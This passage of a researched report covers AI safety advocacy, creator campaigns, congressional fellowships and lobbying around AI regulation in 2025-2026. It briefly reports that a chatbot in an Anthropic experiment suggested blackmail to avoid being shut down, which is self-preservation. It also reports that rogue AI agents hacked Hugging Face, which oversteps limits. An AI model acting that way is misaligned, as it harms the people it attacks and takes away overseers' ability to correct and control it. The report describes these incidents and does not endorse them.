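The post may still have contributed to the hearing. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wrote to Altman on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, he said that "new, disturbing evidence" about the hack had prompted his investigation. But Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reported that his letter also mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above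 10%. OpenAI had redacted much of its account of the hack, so Hawley had enough reason to investigate without Coxon, but the viral warnings gave him something to quote that voters had already heard.

At the hearing, Hawley pitched a bill, not yet introduced, to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) led with how this put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. His bill would be more newsworthy than SB 53 was because it involves a Republican defying his president and a company whose software had broken into another company.

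## Paid video creators and organised campaigns

For about a decade, donors worried about extinction paid nonprofits to persuade universities, AI companies and governments. Some now also fund YouTubers, TikTok creators and student organisers to reach people who don't watch Senate hearings or read newsletters about AI bills. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, cited a "massive awareness gap with the public" in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a *Washington Post* story republished by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

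### Fellowships for creators

The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week residential programme in the Bay Area for people who already make videos or write online. Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started it in January 2026. According to *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, they chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and hoped to find "the next Rob Miles", referring to the British YouTuber who explains AI safety. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's impact on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly posts about AI and jobs.

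At the closing event in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish advised the fellows to drop specialist terms. He used to be a security engineer at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. Ladish practises on strangers in bars and Ubers by telling them "I think we might all die."

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. Creators who choose titles this way will leave viewers with a scarier picture than the research does, even if every title has some basis in the research.

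Frame's second group of fellows started in August 2026. A new "Amplifier" track places some fellows inside safety organisations. *Meet the Fellows* lists one who is helping MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, attract more applicants, and another who is a strategist at the campaign group Irreplaceable. Their work is closer to a press officer's than an independent creator's.

Another programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, ran in Berkeley that July. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at a conference centre popular with rationalists, but had to post a video every day or leave. The videos could be about anything, provided they weren't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. The organisers, Ronny Fernandez and the blogger Aella, tried hard to convince the creators that they didn't have to mention AI, and Fernandez said he would encourage a video arguing against taking extinction seriously. *Plz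 Don’t Kill Us*, an article in Transformer, found no such video among the hundreds its reporter watched.

Winsome Marketing's blog put the programme's fundraising goal at $800,000, with about 60% covered through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An organiser who works for the institute hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. If advertising cost $10 per thousand views, $800,000 would buy 80 million views, and each of the 60 creators would have needed about 1.3 million to match that. Most never went viral. The programme's most-viewed video, which would count towards the total, was about a woman, her best friend and an ex-boyfriend. The organisers also wanted contacts they could call on if any of the creators became famous, a benefit that a count of July's views would miss.

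### Sponsored videos and a film

Paying someone who already has an audience is simpler than building one. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since it opened an accelerator for them in 2025, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI buys sponsorships, one of which drew over 200 times as many views as ControlAI's own channel.

| Video | Link to the safety movement | Views |
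|---|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 to April 2026 | Made by ControlAI | About 8,000 |
| A YouTube collaboration, 2025 | Paid for by ControlAI | 1.6 million |
| An episode of *SciShow* | Sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | Features Ladish | 5.8 million |
| A TikTok about data centres' water use | Made by a Plz Don't Kill Us fellow | Over 6 million |

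ControlAI reached the viewers of *SciShow* without persuading its owner, Hank Green, an author and one of YouTube's best-known science presenters. Green told the *Post* that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously. He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

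*The AI Doc* is a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the safety movement who writes for Techdirt, objects to how the film presents Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. In her account, the film places Harris midway between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, then ends with his call to action and a QR code. She points out that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers who take Harris for a neutral guide should know about the grant, though it doesn't make him insincere.

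Disclosure is easier for sponsored episodes, where the payment is for a specific video, than for fellowships. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and used to post mostly about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about the Hugging Face hack while at Plz Don't Kill Us. Nobody paid for that particular video, but she might never have made it without the programme. The programme's rules, as *Transformer* describes them, cover length, frequency and accuracy but don't require fellows to tell viewers who is paying their rent. Asked whether the programme was manufacturing a movement that looked grassroots, a fellow called Camden said, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure."

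The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the programme a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators a couple of weeks earlier.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI organises protests and local groups in support of an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. It says it has groups in more than 15 countries and has spent less than $600,000 since it began in 2023, which is less than Plz Don't Kill Us hoped to raise for one month. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. In February 2026 PauseAI's British branch marched through London with another group, Pull the Plug. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at 300 and called the march the largest protest yet held specifically about AI.

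Another group, Stop the AI Race, drew about 400 people to a march past AI companies' offices in San Francisco that July, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). The group asks the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others do.

ControlAI focuses on legislators and uses sponsored videos to reach the public. According to a *TIME* article quoted in Ji's *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), it wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and was consulted on the American one that Sanders and Greg Casar introduced. Ji, who opposes both bills, first wrote that ControlAI had drafted both, but later corrected this. Ji also writes that ControlAI's only publicly named funder is the investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round (Jaan Tallinn).

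### Irreplaceable and the charge of astroturfing

Irreplaceable launched in late August 2026 and was soon hiring people to organise student walkouts on more than 100 campuses in the week of 20 October. Its advertisement, *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, offered $2,000 a week for six to eight weeks. Each organiser would recruit and coach student leaders at a dozen "flagship" campuses and help other campuses that signed up on their own. The duties included troubleshooting "flaky teammates" and helping the leaders "see themselves as part of a national movement". The walkouts had one demand, to pause AI and bring it under public control, and the advertisement noted that students would vote two weeks later. Eight or nine organisers with a dozen campuses each could cover 100 campuses for roughly $100,000 to $145,000 in pay.

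Protos, a site that covers cryptocurrency, called the campaign "ostensibly grassroots" in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* and cited an unnamed sceptic who considered it astroturfing. As evidence, it pointed to the paid posts, the lack of any named donors, and the fact that Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Irreplaceable, also works for the Center for AI Safety. Ornstein is in Frame's second group, and Frame introduced him by saying that Irreplaceable "originated from the Center for AI safety" and calling it "cross-partisan".

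The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reported in March 2026 that two employees of the center had incorporated Humans First, a "nonpartisan social movement" whose website didn't mention them, and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Humans First announced a month later, according to The Dossier, that it would focus on conservatives and that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation. Irreplaceable may be that organisation. This is an inference from the timing and from its staff, who are veterans of climate groups, unions and progressive election campaigns.

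Protos published no reply from Irreplaceable. On its home page, Irreplaceable describes itself as "everyday Americans, coming together to take our future back" and as a "people-powered movement", without naming the center or a donor. It openly states its aims, which include preventing AI that poses existential risks.

Paying organisers is not astroturfing in itself, since unions and election campaigns routinely do it, and Irreplaceable advertised the jobs publicly. But anyone reading its home page would conclude that ordinary citizens had started the group. That part of the astroturfing charge is fair, and Irreplaceable could answer most of it by publishing a list of donors.

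The walkouts were smaller than planned. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies in 50 cities and campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Local groups chose their own subjects. Students at Florida A&M University talked mainly about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Colorado the concerns were climate, jobs and a state moratorium on data centres, as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* described. FOX 5 DC's headline, *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, presented the event as a protest against data centres. If the center's staff were paying for students to repeat a script about extinction, they had little success.

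### Elite persuasion or a mass movement

For years most people in AI safety thought they should not involve the public, because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some evidence for this, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned about the danger, helped inspire OpenAI's founding. Researchers and officials were also easier to reach than the public and could act directly.

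Advocates of a mass movement argue that officials who privately agree with them still won't act unless voters push them. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament told it she agreed with its position but needed more public support to act. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even an ingenious policy would achieve little under present political limits, so campaigners have to change what is politically possible. The movement has also lost goodwill by being insular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community were that it was too insular and too theoretical.

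Deciding what a mass movement would be about is harder. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. Irreplaceable therefore starts with other concerns. Its *Our Plan* calls for recruiting members in 2026 from people angry about data centres, electricity bills and layoffs, building a coalition in 2027, putting pressure on candidates in 2028, and securing binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. The timetable is sensible for an ordinary cause, but Jacob Coxon thought that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, and anyone who agrees with him should find it much too slow.

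Irreplaceable models itself on the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. The group's website claims that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". They did, but they did not sign their first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987. Lovely (2026) also looked to the movement for lessons in *Freeze AI!*.

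Safety advocates may also lose control of a coalition they join. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, called them "a very junior partner" in the opposition to AI. He cited the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to prevail when priorities conflict because they have bigger lobbies and more voters. When Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data centre moratorium, only Sanders dwelt on extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts AI's critics with climate campaigners, who disagree about a great deal but all want less warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence share no such goal.

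Campaigners against AI sometimes make conflicting claims. In the most successful AI video from Plz Don't Kill Us, a science communicator attacked misinformation about how much water data centres use. Three months later, protesters at the Irreplaceable rally outside OpenAI carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If the safety movement wants those protesters' support, it has to decide whether to keep correcting them.

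PauseAI tries to avoid the problem by making a single demand and keeping its distance from general hostility to AI. It still uses other grievances as an opening, and one of its campaigns moves from job losses to extinction (PauseAI). Groups can also cooperate more loosely by endorsing a shared statement. The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Endorsers don't have to agree about extinction, so such lists are easy to assemble, but it's hard to know what the members would do together.

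Some outside groups accept the danger but distrust the people warning about it. After AI executives published essays in September 2026, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger. Greer wanted strict regulation that also covered harm already done, according to Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Safety advocates who look close to the companies will struggle to win over such groups. Daniel Kokotajlo told the *Post* that many in the movement were at risk of being "too cozy with AI companies".

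### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours they also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. Those two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

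The suspect's link to the safety movement is partly documented. A Substack account in his name had posted about extinction and about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had also reportedly written 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Posting one or two messages a month on a public server doesn't show that he had any role in PauseAI. The posts and messages also don't prove that he threw the bomb, or why.

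Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Its strategy already treated any association with violence as a possible catastrophe for the movement, and the group promises to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. A website called Acutus nevertheless accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* responded by citing findings from another outlet, Model Republic, and concluded that Acutus and one of its journalists were fake.

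Lehane's argument has some force. *Transformer* acknowledged that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone could see burning down a house as the lesser evil. But people who sincerely believe in the risk can't reasonably be expected to hide it, and Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book the account discussed, want governments to agree to a halt.

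Much of the online approval for the attack also came from people outside the safety movement. *Transformer* found Instagram users, many under their full names, joking about a bail fund, while people who worked on AI quickly condemned the violence. *Transformer* linked the jokes to anger at unaccountable billionaires, which suggests that resentment of the AI industry may matter at least as much as fear of extinction. A campaign that recruits people through that resentment could channel it into peaceful action, as *Transformer* hopes, or intensify it. At the July march in San Francisco, Michaël Trazzi, the former AI researcher who leads Stop the AI Race, had the crowd chanting expletives about Altman and Dario Amodei.

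## How the arguments reach lawmakers and their staff

Campaigners hope that marches and sponsored videos will make voters press their representatives. Other communicators go straight to officials by paying for staff, giving private briefings, testifying, or writing things that officials read. Congress is easy to reach this way because it is short of people who understand AI, and an office without one will often welcome a free specialist. Beth Noveck (2025) told a House panel that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980 and that Congress's research agencies have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s.

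### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, supplies such specialists. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, got it started in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The Tarbell Center has a similar arrangement with newsrooms.

Donors fund Horizon, which picks people with expertise in AI or biosecurity, trains them and helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, says it does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, so a senator's staff presumably have to want the fellow. The host assigns the work and Horizon pays the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch. The fellow and host can agree to a second year, and many fellows then get permanent government jobs.

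Fellows may work on subjects that Horizon's donors care about. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". As a safeguard, the host decides what its fellow does. This is weaker than an editor's control over a Tarbell fellow. An editor can usually tell when a story is slanted, but an office takes a Horizon fellow because its own staff don't know the subject.

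Zwetsloot also says that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. A year later, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this wording. The Tarbell Center softened its call for applicants in a similar way. Outsiders can't tell whether either organisation also changed how it selects people.

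### Politico's investigation

Horizon was little known until October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found more than a dozen funded fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

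Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

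Other critics objected to the ideas. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on existential risk would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress gives a technology issue one burst of attention, so time spent on extinction leaves less for other AI problems. Both also suspected that licensing would protect the biggest AI companies from competitors.

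Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Critics answered that rich companies can afford the burden. Sam Altman favoured licensing, but Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed it that June, which makes it harder to see the proposal as a joint industry plan.

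Politico showed that the fellows worked in Congress, but not that any of them had changed a bill. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor and science law. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

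The claim about crowding out was also untested. At least two Horizon fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September, but so did Raji. The American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held their own Capitol Hill briefing on civil rights and AI the same month. Raji argued that her side had far less money and organisation, which is probably true.

Lazzaro's *Fortune* article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) called the influence covert. That is too strong, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website, though the list didn't make the original donor obvious. Lazzaro also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon's first grant was about 4% of that. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobby on everything from tax to antitrust and their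 lobbyists don't work in senators' offices.

AI companies soon had a similar route to lawmakers. Levine and Zwetsloot had defended Horizon by pointing to older fellowships, including one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the association's new AI fellows in the Senate.

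### The programme since 2023

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025). So Horizon was organisationally independent of Open Philanthropy, as Zwetsloot had said, but still relied heavily on the couple who funded it. Zwetsloot had declined to tell Politico what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy.

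The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. The conservative Heritage Foundation was among the think tanks that had taken fellows. These placements don't suggest a partisan project, although a donor seeking influence would also want allies in both parties.

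The article focused on export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. Horizon's profiles described one fellow who had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Hawkishness on China is common among Republicans, so Banks probably did not need a fellow to suggest the idea. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final version.

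A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows doubt both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against predictions of an AI apocalypse. This source is not neutral, though readers can check the published essays themselves.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors written during the Biden administration, counted more than 50 fellows. All had found placements, and all who had finished were still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge saw this as proof of success, whereas the Examiner saw it as a way for the donors' influence to outlast the grant. Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and other people in Washington policy circles to assess how well Horizon places people, and acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. It did not try to measure the effect on policy, which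 both the donors and the critics most need to know.

### Experts in the room

Offices without a fellow can still call a think tank, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, has supported several. It gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the center's 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. In April 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed contacts a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made the request because the proposal was unfinished, and that no funder can influence RAND's conclusions.

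Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk that September. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is unusually good evidence of influence because Romney was speaking on the record about named witnesses, but it shows only that the testimony strengthened a fear he already had.

Jason Matheny, then RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Examiner. President Biden signed an executive order on AI within days. Matheny knew the work well, but he was also praising his own staff. If RAND did help to shape the order, the result lasted less than 15 months, because President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

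Experts had worried some members well before Jacob Coxon resigned. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was on the panel, though AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reported that he warned about America losing its lead. Members also raised fake pornographic images, chatbots that handle government data and AI's energy use. Many of them were uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, so the company's announcement helped the communicators make their case.

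### Texts that officials read

Written arguments can reach officials whom no expert has briefed, but it is hard to know which texts changed anyone's mind. Shakeel Hashim's Washington contacts mostly credited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but they were unnamed and were talking about the city as a whole.

Representative Greg Casar gave a better example in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he argued that if chief executives such as Altman and Dario Amodei were "signing onto statements" comparing AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons, then AI needed a federal agency like the one for nuclear weapons. He was probably referring to the 2023 statement, which both men signed, and using it to justify a particular provision of a bill. He may have believed in the provision anyway and cited the signatures because they were persuasive.

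In Britain the usual example is an essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which the *Financial Times* published in April 2023. Two months later Rishi Sunak's government appointed him to chair its new AI taskforce, which had £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. The timing suggests that the essay may have influenced the appointment, and it must at least have shown ministers what kind of chairman they were getting. But Hogarth had co-written a well-known annual report on AI since 2018 and had invested in many AI companies, so he was a natural candidate even without the essay. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. An account from an official who took part in the appointment would be much stronger evidence than the timing.

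Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Casar came to fear extinction directly from reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Casar's public explanations suggest other causes. On 10 August 2026 he led letters demanding that AI executives testify and explain recent hacking by their models, according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*. Two days later, Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) described him as focused on data privacy and surveillance. Three weeks after that, he was proposing to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz could still be right, since he claims only that the book laid the groundwork for Casar's reaction to the Hugging Face attack. A politician also has good reasons not to cite a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

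Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He had been warning about superintelligent AI since at least 2007, so he was using the book to support a view he already held.

### Requests for meetings in September 2026

Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026, soon after Coxon resigned, he arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six came, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left. He gave this account to *Intelligencer*, and Mowshowitz quoted it. Soares has an interest in sounding sought after, but his account is consistent with *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), an *Axios* article that described dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, calling for action within three days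 of Coxon's thread.

Bernie Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks the following week. The Future of Life Institute held its one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, with scheduled speakers including Sanders, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn (Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026)). The next day, a bipartisan group of representatives asked House leaders to advance AI safeguards before a true catastrophe occurs.

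A communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* thought most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. That may well be true. Researchers had testified for years, but a committee hearing reaches only the few members who attend. Some of the politicians who heard Coxon were unimpressed. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that lawmakers could simply use existing laws.

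The proposals that lawmakers promoted that month varied enormously in strength.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September |
| Kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers build in an off switch that a person controls | Introduced by 11 September |
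| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have the federal standards agency write voluntary practices for tracking AI agents | Introduced in September |
| Testing bill | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), in talks with Ted Cruz (Republican) | Make developers test models with government experts | Under negotiation |
| Select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego and Lieu (Democrats) | Give AI its own panel in Congress | Under discussion |

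Coxon can't have caused the strongest of these measures, the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Bernie Sanders's Senate office published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, although Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* lists the ban among measures that followed warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Sanders had already told three AI companies to pause on 10 August, citing the hacking incidents and the risk of new bioweapons. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also treats those incidents as the main cause of Congress's interest. Most likely, the hacks led to the bills, and Coxon then prompted many members to ask about them.

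The wording of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* will probably change in negotiation. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and some of today's models arguably qualify.

### From meetings to laws

Access is the easiest kind of influence to document. Safety advocates clearly have it, through Horizon's placements, the witness lists and Soares's crowded conference room. But AI companies have it too, on better terms. Gold (2026) reported in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the technology executives arriving in the last week of September were more likely to be celebrated than reprimanded, despite a weekend of alarming headlines about AI agents. By late October, however, lawmakers and White House officials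 saw the executives as a political liability, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

Evidence that the advocates changed what Congress discusses is weaker, though still substantial. Before 2023 few members talked about losing control of AI. By September 2026 members of both parties were writing bills about it, and several cited warnings from researchers or executives. Nobody can say how much of that would have happened without the advocates once AI models had broken into a company. Their best claim to influence is that they had arguments, witnesses and draft remedies ready when the hack made Congress want them.

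Congress went home in mid-September without passing any AI regulation, and none of the proposals in the table had become law by early December. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found little agreement among members despite the warnings about AI risk. The bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee had OpenAI's support. At least 105 members had household investments in AI or the companies that supply it, worth between $75 million and $287 million. These holdings may discourage regulation, but some heavily invested members have backed stronger rules.

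At the state level, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted safety laws for frontier AI, and on 3 September their sponsors jointly called the recent hacking a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). The record of outside groups' involvement is clearest in California, where they can formally sponsor a legislator's bill. Encode, an advocacy group that Jaan Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute both support, was an official sponsor of SB 53. This links a group funded by the safety movement to a law in force, and no Horizon placement or open letter has yet been linked to one. SB 53 is much weaker, though, than the bill the movement wanted first.

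By 1 December, Amodei had proposed legislation of his own, and safety experts complained that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Sanders and Casar were still pressing for their ban. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", though he seemed to be using the word as a grander name for AI in general.

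## The campaign against the safety advocates

Organised opponents of the safety advocates use many of the same methods. Technology investors fund election committees and pay influencers to argue for light regulation, usually by saying that America must stay ahead of China. In September 2026 the Trump administration joined the campaign and made effective altruism its main target.

### Leading the Future

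The best-known opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). It wants a single federal AI law to override the states' laws.

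Leading the Future copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman. Fortune (2025) reported that Fairshake spent $10 million in 2024 to oppose Katie Porter, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in California and lost. Spending like this also influences politicians who aren't targets, because they can see that opposing the industry might bring similar spending against them. By mid-October 2026 Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

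OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money personally and that no outside group speaks for the company. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, says he helped set up Leading the Future but has given it no feedback since the launch. Few people in Washington seem to make this distinction. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, says congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants". Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees protested. This was apparently a second gift, since federal records in November still listed $25 million from him and his wife.

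### Paid influencers and invented people

Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, can legally keep its donors secret under American law. In spring 2026 it ran an influencer campaign, which the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed in *WIRED* after receiving an offer to take part. Lifestyle influencers began by praising American innovation. One with 1.4 million followers marked an Instagram post as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. The post now mentions Build American AI, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*.

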